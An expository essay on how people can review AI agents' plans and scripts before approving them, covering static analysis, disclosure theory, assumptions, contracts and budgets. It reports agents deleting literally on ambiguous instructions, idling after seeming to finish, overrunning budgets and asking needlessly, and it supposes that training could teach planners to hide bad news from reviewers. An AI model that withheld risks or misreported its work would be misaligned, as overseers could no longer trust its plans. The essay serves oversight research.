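One user moved the Steam folder, restarted the program and lost every file he owned, including those on his 3-terabyte external backup drive, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. Valve said it had received only a handful of such reports. It had fixed the bug by 20 January, according to Linux Today's *Linux Is Safe Again, Valve Fixes Steam Bug* (2015).

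Anyone who knows the shell would read the deletion command as "delete the contents of the Steam folder". GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) found the comment "Scary!" directly above it, so somebody at Valve had noticed that it was dangerous. But to foresee the disaster, a reader had to ask what the variable would contain if a command 342 lines earlier failed.

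The same kind of mistake is possible in much shorter scripts. *ShellVis* (2026), a study of a tool for writing shell scripts, gave participants a script of a few lines, presented as a code assistant's work. The script deletes the folder of each user named in a file, but the file contained one blank line. With no name to add after `users/`, the script would delete `users/` itself, the folder containing every user's data.

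The backup script has this weakness too. If the register is offline and its library returns an empty list instead of an error, `held` will be empty, every old backup will pass the test, and the script will try to delete all 300. A line that stops the script when `held` is empty would prevent this.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more careful reader might have caught the Steam bug, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no method of checking programs can always succeed. Let φₚ be the function that program p computes, so that φₚ(x) is its output on input x, or undefined if p never finishes on x. Let C be a set containing some, but not all, of the functions that programs compute. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program p whether φₚ belongs to C.

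A short argument gives the same result for deletions. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script will ever delete backup b502. Take any program P and write this script, which runs P in a simulator where it can't touch the storage:

```python
simulate(P)
storage.delete("b502")
```

The script deletes b502 exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

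Some people conclude that human review of programs is unreliable. A reviewer with software tools still follows a procedure, and if an algorithm could carry out that procedure, there are programs she would misjudge or be unable to judge.

This is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because the theorem is about a single method that works for every program. The records manager needs an answer about one script, and she can reject any script whose behavior she can't determine. The clean-up script is easy to check. Its only delete command comes after the test `b.id not in held`, so it never issues a delete for a backup on the list it fetched. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that may return "unknown". Such a checker will reject some harmless scripts, but an agent can usually write a simpler version with little effort.

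Restricted languages make more questions decidable. A PDDL plan has no loops or conditions, so VAL can simply work through it. If a language allows loops only over finite lists, every script in it finishes, so a checker can simulate a script to find out what it would do to a particular catalogue and register. But if the language includes ordinary arithmetic, questions about every possible catalogue can still be undecidable. Some robot systems already restrict programs in a related way. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes one called Code-BT, which converts generated programs into behaviour trees, a standard format for robot controllers, to keep their execution within limits.

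For ordinary scripts, the practical limit on analysis is often time. Lazarek and colleagues built an analyser called SaSh and ran it on 119 correct shell scripts. It finished analysing 77 within a second and 110 within a minute, but had not finished three after an hour.

### Moving the work to a checker

Types are the most familiar way to have software do part of the inspection. A type is a label for a kind of value, such as a number or a backup identifier, and a type checker checks before execution that each operation receives the kind it expects. If the register's identifiers and the storage system's had different types, a checker could reject the comparison that never matches.

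*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar types for the text that shell commands pass to one another. In one of its examples, a faulty repair of the Steam script searches for a line beginning with "desc", although the real line begins with "Description". The search finds nothing, so a variable stays empty and the script can again delete far too much. The proposed types would reveal that no line of the input can match the search. But types don't show whether a value is right, since an empty list of holds has the same type as a full one.

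Static analysis, which examines what a program could do without running it, can catch some of these cases. On the Steam script, SaSh considers both outcomes of the command that enters the folder. For the outcome where it fails, SaSh records that `STEAMROOT` is empty, carries that fact forward to the deletion, and reports that the script may delete everything. SaSh analyzed the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds.

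Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 programs with 116 known bugs. It found 115, while ShellCheck, a popular tool that looks for suspicious patterns in the text, found 42. This result probably overstates how well SaSh finds bugs, because its designers chose which kinds to look for after reviewing these same programs. But SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, whose maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes when the paper was written.

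The bug it missed is in a script that sets up a Debian Linux system. When run with one option, the script prints a list of software packages and then deletes the folder the user named. Scripts often delete such folders on purpose, so only someone who knew what the option was for could tell this was a mistake.

A lack of warnings doesn't prove that a script is safe either. To keep the analysis manageable, SaSh assumes that most commands succeed, follows most loops only three times, and treats any command it has no description of as having no effect. Experts wrote the descriptions by hand as preconditions and effects, so an omission in them causes the same problem as an omission in a PDDL domain. *Caruca* (2025) derives such descriptions automatically by running each command and comparing the files before and after.

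An unsafe case is easy to miss. One repair that Lazarek and colleagues discuss runs the deletion only if `STEAMROOT` isn't empty. They call it safe in every environment, and SaSh doesn't warn about it. But if someone put the script in the top-level folder and started it there as `./update.sh`, the variable would be `/`, which isn't empty, and the script would delete everything. Few people would install Steam there. The repair in the 2025 paper, which checks whether the path leads to the top-level folder, also covers this case.

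Restricted permissions limit the damage a script can do, whatever it contains. In the Steam case, users could erase only files they had permission to change. This protected the operating system, but CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* notes that those files included nearly all of a user's own, such as photos. OpenAI runs its models' programs in an isolated environment with no direct network access, where they can affect other systems only through tools the developer has enabled. If the company gave its agent an account that can't override legal holds, the storage system would block deletion of the twelve held backups even if `held` were empty, but the account could still delete the other 988.

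In *Code as Policies*, Liang and colleagues also restricted programs, running them only after checking that they contained no import statements and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. Banning these functions especially helps a reviewer, because she can't read code that the program won't receive until it runs. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* warns of a similar risk when a system runs tool results as code. The check doesn't restrict how the robot moves, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

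George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) leaves the hardest work to the program's author. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the author sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's software works out from the program what needs proving, then checks the proof. Checking a proof, like checking a plan, is usually much easier than finding one, and the receiver doesn't have to trust the author. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

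For the backups, the policy could be that the script may delete a backup only if its identifier isn't in `held`. The checker would then require a proof that this is true whenever the script reaches the delete command. The proof takes one step:

(age > 90 and id ∉ held) ⇒ id ∉ held

The manager would have to read the policy and agree with it, instead of reading the script. The company would also have to trust the checker and its description of how Python and the storage system behave. If the register returned an empty list, the script would try to delete the twelve held backups, and the proof would still be valid. A stricter policy could require the script to stop when the list is empty, but somebody would have to anticipate that case.

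## Ambiguity and omission in plans written in ordinary language

A records manager who can't read PDDL or Python can still read a plan in English. Several companies now offer coding agents that write such a plan for the user to approve. No validator can check the plan directly, because its words have no fixed definitions. The manager has to work out what each sentence means and notice anything the planner left out.

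### The plans that agents submit

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The user can also send the plan back with comments or rewrite it in a text editor before the agent proceeds. For example, the user could change "delete old backups" to "delete backups created more than 90 days ago".

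Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar mode where the agent can search the code and ask clarifying questions but can't modify files. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning when requirements are unclear or a change would have a large impact, and skipping it for obvious bug fixes. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, but this works only if the agent detects the ambiguity.

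Anthropic prescribes the steps of approval but not the contents of the plan, so the model decides whether to mention legal holds. If the user misses an ambiguity and approval starts auto mode, the ambiguity is also unlikely to come up later, because this mode nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask questions. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocks mass deletion on cloud storage by default, so it might well stop the backup clean-up, but many misread instructions lead to less conspicuous actions. In one of its courses, Anthropic says it expects auto mode to become the default for routine work once a team has good tests and other safeguards.

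Computer-use agents, which operate a computer by clicking and typing, often act without review. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested them with simulated users. On tasks that involved taking an action, the agents asked a question in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review first and 16% of runs where the user had told them to go ahead. In the first group, they mostly asked for confirmation.

### Unclear words and missing facts

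An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more meanings. In "delete old, unused backups", "old" could mean that a backup is over 90 days old or that a newer one has replaced it. "Unused" is vague, meaning it has no sharp boundary, so it is unclear whether the agent may delete a backup that somebody opened once last spring.

An omission leaves out a fact that matters to the reviewer, as when a plan lists 300 backups for deletion but doesn't mention that twelve are under legal hold. Selective emphasis presents true facts in a misleading way. For example, a plan might open with a saving of $4,000 a year and mention the legal holds only in its last line.

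The manager can settle an ambiguity by asking which meaning the planner had in mind. If a word is vague, somebody has to choose a cut-off that may not have existed before. An omission is harder to deal with because the plan contains no word for her to question.

When a plan emphasizes some facts over others, a reviewer has all the facts but may weigh them badly. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment that shows how much presentation can change a judgment, in which people estimated the same death rate in one of two ways. People who estimated how many of every 100,000 diabetics die of the disease gave an average of 487. Others estimated how many survive for each one who dies, and their answers were equivalent to 52 deaths per 100,000.

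### Why readers trust silence

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people understand more than a speaker's words literally mean. They assume that the speaker is cooperating with them, which Grice spelled out in four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or have no evidence for.
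- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Suppose the manager reads a plan that doesn't mention legal holds. She concludes that none of these backups is under hold, because a hold would matter to her decision and a cooperative writer who knew about one would have told her. This is a sensible way to read a note from an experienced colleague, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the planner never checked the register, didn't realise that holds matter, or would rather have the plan approved.

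A reader who expects the writer to be clear can also miss an ambiguity, because she will usually settle on the first sensible meaning that occurs to her. If the manager thinks of old backups as those over 90 days old, she may never notice that "old" could mean something else.

How readers interpret an omission depends on what they expect the document to contain. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. Readers will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because they expect a reference to praise the candidate's work in the subject. Readers of a plan expect warnings where they are needed, so they count the absence of a warning in the plan's favour.

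### The fault-tree experiments

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published experiments on whether people notice when part of a list is missing. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. It showed six categories of reasons a car might not start (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief), each with more specific causes, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

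Some participants saw a tree with three of its six main branches removed. If they had allowed for this, they would have moved the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems". The table compares what they did with that ideal, using figures from Slovic and colleagues.

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | |
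| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students assigned most of the omitted branches' share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. A reviewer who makes the same mistake would miss the omitted risk and think the whole plan safer than if the risk had been listed.

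The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. The difference seems somewhat larger than that, because when the same three branches were missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students about 16%, although the groups of mechanics were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

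The instructions had warned all participants that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Ending a plan with a line such as "other risks may exist" will therefore probably do little good. But the participants were asked to estimate shares, and a reviewer whose job is to find omissions may do better.

In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The causes may be hard to think of, people may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust that the tree lists everything important. The third explanation is close to Grice's account, and it would give a reviewer reason to ask where a list came from before relying on it. If the causes are hard to think of, distrusting the author won't help much, and the reviewer would do better to write her own list of risks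 before reading the plan.

### When silence gives bad news away

A reader who distrusts silence can sometimes force a planner to reveal everything. Two economists published versions of this argument in 1981, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In one of Milgrom's applications, customers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. For a planner that knows of zero to four side effects, the premises are:

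1. The planner knows how many side effects there are, and the reviewer knows that it knows.
2. The planner can prove the number at no cost. It may stay silent, but it can't get away with a false number.
3. The planner wants the reviewer to believe that the number is low, and she knows this.
4. The reviewer treats silence as a choice and works out which planners would make it.

Suppose a plan is equally likely to have zero, one, two, three or four side effects. If every planner stayed silent, the manager's best estimate would be the average, two. A planner whose plan has none or only one would then do better by proving it. Once those planners speak up, silence can only come from planners whose plans have two or more, so her estimate rises to three. A planner whose plan has two then has a reason to speak as well.

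| Side effects of the silent planners | Manager's estimate when she sees silence | Planners that now gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | none |

Economists call this process unraveling. At the end, only a planner with four side effects has no reason to disclose its number, so the manager can infer the number from its silence. She can get the same result immediately by announcing that she will treat any plan without a number as having four side effects. A planner with fewer then benefits from proving it, while staying silent doesn't help a planner with four.

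A planner can show that a side effect exists by naming it, but for many plans it can't prove that there are none, because it would have to rule out every possibility. Checking the register can settle whether any of the 288 backups is under legal hold, but no comparable list could show that nobody will ever need one of them.

The argument also assumes that readers judge disclosed information correctly. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA came to regret raising the hypothetical risks of their work, because people in the public debate soon forgot that the risks were hypothetical. An honest planner could therefore have a reason to leave out a remote risk. Disclosure may also be costly, in which case sellers below some level of quality keep quiet, as *Information Divergence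 and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes.

### Planners that don't know and readers who trust too much

Company managers often keep earnings forecasts to themselves, although theory predicts that they would publish them. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains this by dropping the assumption that investors know managers have a forecast. If some managers have none, a manager with a bad forecast can stay silent and appear to have none either.

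The same can happen with side effects. Suppose 20 planners submit one plan each, and ten of them never checked for side effects and can't prove that they didn't check. Those ten plans average two side effects each, or 20 in total. Of the ten planners that did check, two found no side effects, two found one, and so on up to four. If the planners that found three or four stay silent, the manager sees 14 silent planners whose plans have 20 + 6 + 8 = 34 side effects, or about 2.4 each. A planner that found three looks better if it stays silent, while one that found two looks better if it reports them. No planner has a reason to change, so unraveling stops.

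The manager's estimate is right on average, but she can't tell the four planners that are hiding something from the ten that don't know. This is a realistic problem with AI agents, because a model may write a confident plan without having opened the register. A record of what the agent read would help her more than a better-written plan. If the record shows that the agent looked up the holds, she knows it isn't one of the planners that never checked, and she can again assume the worst when its plan doesn't mention them.

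Unraveling also fails if readers are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback. In the side-effects example, a manager who always took silence to mean two side effects would underestimate the number in plans with three or four by 1.5 on average, and the planners who wrote those plans would have no reason to speak.

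Jin and colleagues also found that senders' beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average, and how much a sender withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. An AI planner could likewise learn to withhold information without intending to deceive. If its training rewarded plans that people approved, and people approved more plans when bad news was missing, training would favour leaving it out. The finding about feedback suggests that telling reviewers afterwards what their approved plans had left out could be a partial remedy.

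### Required fields and controlled languages

A form with required fields makes some omissions visible, like the fixed bundle proposed for network changes. The company could require every deletion plan to state how many of the listed backups are under legal hold, and accept only a number or "not checked". A planner that hasn't opened the register then has to enter "not checked" or give a false answer, which somebody can later check against the register. The manager can reject every plan that contains "not checked". The field also puts the number in a fixed place, so the planner can't bury it below the savings.

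However, a form will only have a field for legal holds if somebody thought of them beforehand, just as with the PDDL domain. A form can omit risks as a fault tree can omit branches, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that a reviewer who sees every field filled in may worry less about risks that have no field. An "other risks" field probably wouldn't solve this, since the fault tree had a similar catch-all branch.

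A controlled language is a restricted version of ordinary language with a fixed vocabulary and grammar. Aerospace companies write maintenance manuals in one called Simplified Technical English. For the backups, a controlled vocabulary could define "delete" as "remove permanently" and ban "old" and "unused", so that the planner has to write a number of days. Its grammar could also prevent misreadings. The age in "delete backups of servers that are over 90 days old" could apply to the backups or to the servers. A grammar that requires "delete each backup that is over 90 days old" makes it apply only to the backups.

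These rules deal well with ambiguity and fairly well with vagueness. They don't prevent omissions, since a planner can write in controlled English and still leave out the legal holds. They may also mislead a reader who hasn't learned the definitions. If "archive" means "move to cheaper storage and delete after a year", a manager who knows only the everyday meaning could approve a deletion she didn't intend.

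### Whether models notice ambiguity and ask

A clarifying question can deal with a problem that nobody foresaw, whereas forms and vocabularies only help with problems their designers anticipated. But the agent has to recognise that something is unclear and then decide to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could recognise ambiguous questions, but when they had to answer them, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

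The latest computer-use agents ask users questions more often, but still not very often. In *PersonaCUABench*, users left out the most requirements on tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Some of these tasks needed no question, so the right rate is below 100%.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) comes closer to showing that agents fail to ask necessary questions. The agent received a corrupted task description and could get the full original by asking about the missing requirement. In a simulated science laboratory, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 62 episodes that it had completed with the full description, and in 59 of them it asked no questions. In some, it chose a box without asking for the missing sorting rule. These figures cover only failures, so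 they don't show how often the model asked and then succeeded.

Ambiguous verbs cause trouble when one of their meanings is much riskier than the other. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes cases where "finalize" could mean saving something or sending it, and where "reconcile" could be a request for information or for changes. Claude Opus saved instead of sending, which happened to be safe, but it didn't mention the ambiguity. In two other cases, agents carried out ambiguous destructive instructions literally. *ClarEval* (2026) removed goals and premises from programming problems or made terms ambiguous, and also found that the eleven coding agents it tested struggled with ambiguous terms.

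Agents can avoid many of these mistakes by asking questions. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents machine-learning tasks that didn't state the objective. In 5% to 18% of runs, depending on the model, the agent produced a serious solution to the wrong problem without any warning. When the agents could ask, this fell to 4% or less for every model. Even then, the weaker models sometimes submitted a trivial answer instead of a real attempt.

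In that test, the answers came from a source that knew the true objective. Real users may not know the answer, or may give a wrong one. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. The simulated users' answers contradicted the task 9% of the time. On one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four users chose 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. When runs of the same task were compared, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five.

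An agent that asks about everything wastes its user's time. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents ended clear tasks with a question instead of doing the work. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also completed the fewest clear tasks. Those two results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are partly linked by definition, because a question counted only if the agent had changed nothing and failed the task. If a person had been there to answer, some of those questions would have delayed the task by a minute instead of ending it.

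Frequent interruptions can also discourage users from reviewing plans. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a developer recalls that an early version of plan mode asked for approval so often that he never really used it.

A written plan can help settle some ambiguities because the agent can state its interpretation as an assumption without stopping to ask. One task in *Ambig-DS* was to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed. The task omitted its scoring rule, which rewarded agents for ranking the requests by probability, and one agent gave each request a plain yes or no instead. If its plan had included the line "predict yes or no for each request", the user could have corrected the mistake before the agent built anything.

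## Stating assumptions, expected effects and resource limits

The line "predict yes or no for each request" is an annotation, information that a planner attaches to a step. Besides assumptions, a planner can attach what it expects the step to change, how much of each resource the step may use, and when the executor should stop.

### One deletion step in full

Suppose the backup plan begins with the step "delete backup 417". A full annotation might look like this:

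| Entry | Text in the plan | What the records manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Free 40 GB by removing a backup over 90 days old | Whether the step serves the request |
| Assumptions | The register of legal holds is complete and doesn't list b417 | The entry for b417, and whether the lawyers have holds they haven't entered yet |
| Expected effect | The catalogue shrinks from 1,000 backups to 999 | The catalogue, once the step has run |
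| Possible side effects | Later backups that store only the changes since b417 become unusable | Whether any such backups exist |
| Reversibility | None, because the storage service keeps no copy | The service's settings, and whether the step needs a closer look |
| Resource limit | One request, at most two retries, 60 seconds | Whether any software enforces the limit |
| Stopping condition | Stop the whole clean-up if the register is offline or empty, or if more than one backup disappears | Whether the executor can detect these events |

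The expected effect resembles an effect in PDDL, but it is a prediction about the real catalogue. The manager can't check it before she approves the plan, but software can compare it with the catalogue before the next deletion. If only 998 backups remain, something has gone wrong, and there is still time to stop the other 287 deletions.

Seven for each of 288 deletions would make 2,016 entries, more than a reviewer is likely to read. The planner should write the shared entries once and add separate ones only for steps that differ.

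### Causal links

A list of steps gives their order but not the reason for it. A causal link records the reason by naming a step that makes a condition true, the condition, and a later step that needs it:

open-vault —(vault-open)→ delete b417

Austin Tate invented causal links in 1977 for a planner called NONLIN. They are especially useful when a plan leaves the order of some steps undecided. Suppose the company's security rules add a step that closes the vault, but the plan doesn't specify when. The new step threatens the link because it could come between the link's two steps and make `vault-open` false. A planner removes such a threat by moving the new step before the link's first step or after its second. The vault is already closed at the start, so the planner should close it after the final deletion.

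Links also help a reviewer edit a plan. If the manager removes "check the register" to save time, the links show that 288 deletions depended on it.

Planners that use causal links usually treat the initial state as a dummy first step that supplies every fact true at the start. The PDDL plan for the full clean-up requires 865 facts. Opening the vault supplies 288 of them, one for each deletion. The other 577, two thirds of the total, come from the dummy step, so they depend on how someone described the world before planning began.

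The search for threats covers only steps in the plan. If a lawyer puts b417 under hold after the register check, the condition for deleting it becomes false, but the planner won't have found a threat because the lawyer's action isn't a step in the plan.

### Finding the assumptions that matter most

The manager can't investigate 577 facts with equal care. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a way to choose among assumptions, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army's long-range planning. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

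1. Identify the important assumptions, whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, events that clearly show an assumption becoming more vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption true.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

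In a later book with the same title, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". For the clean-up, "the register lists every hold" is load-bearing, because the plan would destroy evidence if that assumption were false. It is also vulnerable, since a new lawsuit could begin any day. A letter from a court would be a signpost. Asking the lawyers to enter all pending holds before the clean-up would be a shaping action, and moving the old backups to a locked folder for a month before deleting them would be a hedging action. "Storage prices will stay the same" isn't load-bearing if the company would delete the backups anyway.

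Dewar and colleagues applied the method to a concept for how the Army would fight up to 15 years later. They found 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents left unstated. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside allies wasn't load-bearing, even though the Army had spent a great deal preparing for it, because the concept would be the same if the Army fought alone. The unstated assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing. Dewar and colleagues print nine examples and consider only the unstated ones arguably important. An agent's list of assumptions could likewise be accurate but omit the most important ones.

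Dewar recommends presenting the list as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites a newcomer to add one. He reports that people have found some of the most critical assumptions this way. The fault-tree experiments suggest that this caveat does little by itself, so asking the reviewer directly for a missing assumption is probably better.

The evidence for the method comes mostly from its developers' experience. In late 2000, they pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done so. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that no short-term test can prove a planning method works, and judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

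### What a guarantee is worth when its assumption fails

Engineers who build systems from separate components write assumptions more strictly, as assume-guarantee contracts. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) gives an early version. A behaviour is one complete way that a run could go. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. A component with behaviours M meets the contract when every behaviour in M that satisfies A also satisfies G:

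M ∩ A ⊆ G

For the clean-up script, let A be "the register returns every hold" and G be "no held backup disappears". There are four kinds of run to consider:

| Run | A holds | G holds | Contract allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, script deletes 288 backups | yes | yes | yes |
| Full list, script deletes 300 | yes | no | no |
| Empty list, script deletes 300 | no | no | yes |
| Empty list, script deletes nothing | no | yes | yes |

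The contract allows the script to destroy all twelve held backups if the register returns an empty list. In general, if A is false in every run, then M ∩ A is the empty set, which is a subset of every G, so the component meets the contract whatever it does. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) makes this explicit with an equivalent form of the contract, whose guarantee is "either A is false or G is true".

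A planner can therefore offer an impressive guarantee by assuming a lot. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives a standard rule for comparing contracts of this form. One contract is at least as strong as another if its assumption covers every behaviour the other's assumption covers, and its guarantee allows no behaviour the other's guarantee rules out.

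The manager can also ask for a second contract for runs in which A fails. Let D be the set of runs in which the script deletes nothing, and require that M ∩ (not A) ⊆ D. A run with no deletions can't delete a held backup, so D ⊆ G. Together the two contracts give M ⊆ G, so the held backups are safe in every run.

To meet the second contract, the script has to detect that A is false. It can detect an empty list, but it can't distinguish a list that lacks only b502 from a complete one. A stopping condition should therefore name events the executor can observe, and the manager has to check the rest of the assumption some other way.

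### Estimates and enforced limits

In late 2025, two of a team's four research agents spent eleven days stuck in a loop of asking for clarification. The engineers found out when they received a bill for $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, report that the system had no budget and no stopping condition.

Ye and Tan propose contracts that give each agent a limit on total duration and a separate budget for every resource, such as money, computing time, calls to outside services, and tokens. The work ends when any one of these runs out. If the agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out must fit within its own. These contracts differ from assume-guarantee contracts in that their main purpose is to limit what an agent uses.

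The "60 seconds" in the deletion step could be an estimate of how long the step will take or a cap that software enforces. If the step needs more time, it would run past an estimate and finish later than the manager expected, but a cap would stop it before it finished. Stopping after 140 deletions would do little harm, since the agent could delete the other 148 backups later, but stopping halfway through moving a database could leave the company without a usable copy. A plan with a cap should therefore describe what an interrupted step leaves behind.

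An agent may exceed a limit that is only written into its instructions. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets set in the prompt. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set time. GPT-6 Astra's running time typically differed from the request by a factor of 1.2, and Claude Fable 5.1's by a factor of 2.9. Agents also didn't always spend the time on useful work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

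An agent can exceed even an enforced cap. Ye and Tan note that software can count tokens only after the agent has used them. If the software checks a $5 budget between calls and one call can cost up to $1, the agent could spend almost $6. A spending cap may also do little to limit harm, because deleting all 300 backups costs almost nothing. A cap of 288 deletions would be more relevant, though it wouldn't ensure that the agent deletes the right backups.

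Limits on separate steps can make a plan look more predictable than it is. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of staying within its limit. The chance that at least one goes over is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.60 = 0.40

Reducing this 40% to 5% would require each step to have about a 99.5% chance of staying within its limit. If the steps aren't independent, for example because one slow storage service delays them all, the chance of at least one overrun may be lower, but overruns are likely to happen together. A single budget for the whole plan avoids part of the problem, because steps that finish early can make up for others that run late.

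### How well agents predict their own work

An agent's own forecast is an obvious starting point for setting these limits. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs without a limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes. The actual medians were 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high. Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average on both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found larger errors, by factors of five to ten, but on only six agentic tasks.

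Agents have tended to underestimate how many tokens they will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models inspect 500 software problems and predict how many tokens solving each would take. All eight predicted too few. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. Predicting used more than twice as many tokens as solving for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as many for GPT-5.2.

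These models are now old, and newer ones may predict better, but part of the difficulty is that cost varies between runs of the same task. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on each problem, the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. A range would therefore represent the expected cost better than a single number. *TokenCast* (2026) also collects forecasts during a run, when completed calls provide some evidence about the remaining cost.

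Predictions of success are the most misleading. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after seeing the result |
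|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work, but by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. A stopping condition such as "stop if your confidence drops below 50%" would therefore have ended many successful runs too. The estimates would also be a poor basis for deciding when to ask a human before starting, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends when the chance of success is low. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so the rule would almost never have applied. Newer models succeed more often, which would narrow the gap between confidence and success rate even if they remained just as confident.

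*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate. It concludes that the scores can help rank cases but aren't probabilities unless recalibrated against past results. Even the ranking was weak in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues. When one task would succeed and another would fail, the estimates made before starting rated the successful task higher only 53% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

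Asking for criticism helped somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, it rated 45% of failed solutions at least 70% likely to be correct, down from 72%. A manager who wants an agent's opinion of a plan should therefore ask what could go wrong.

### Annotations supplied with a tool

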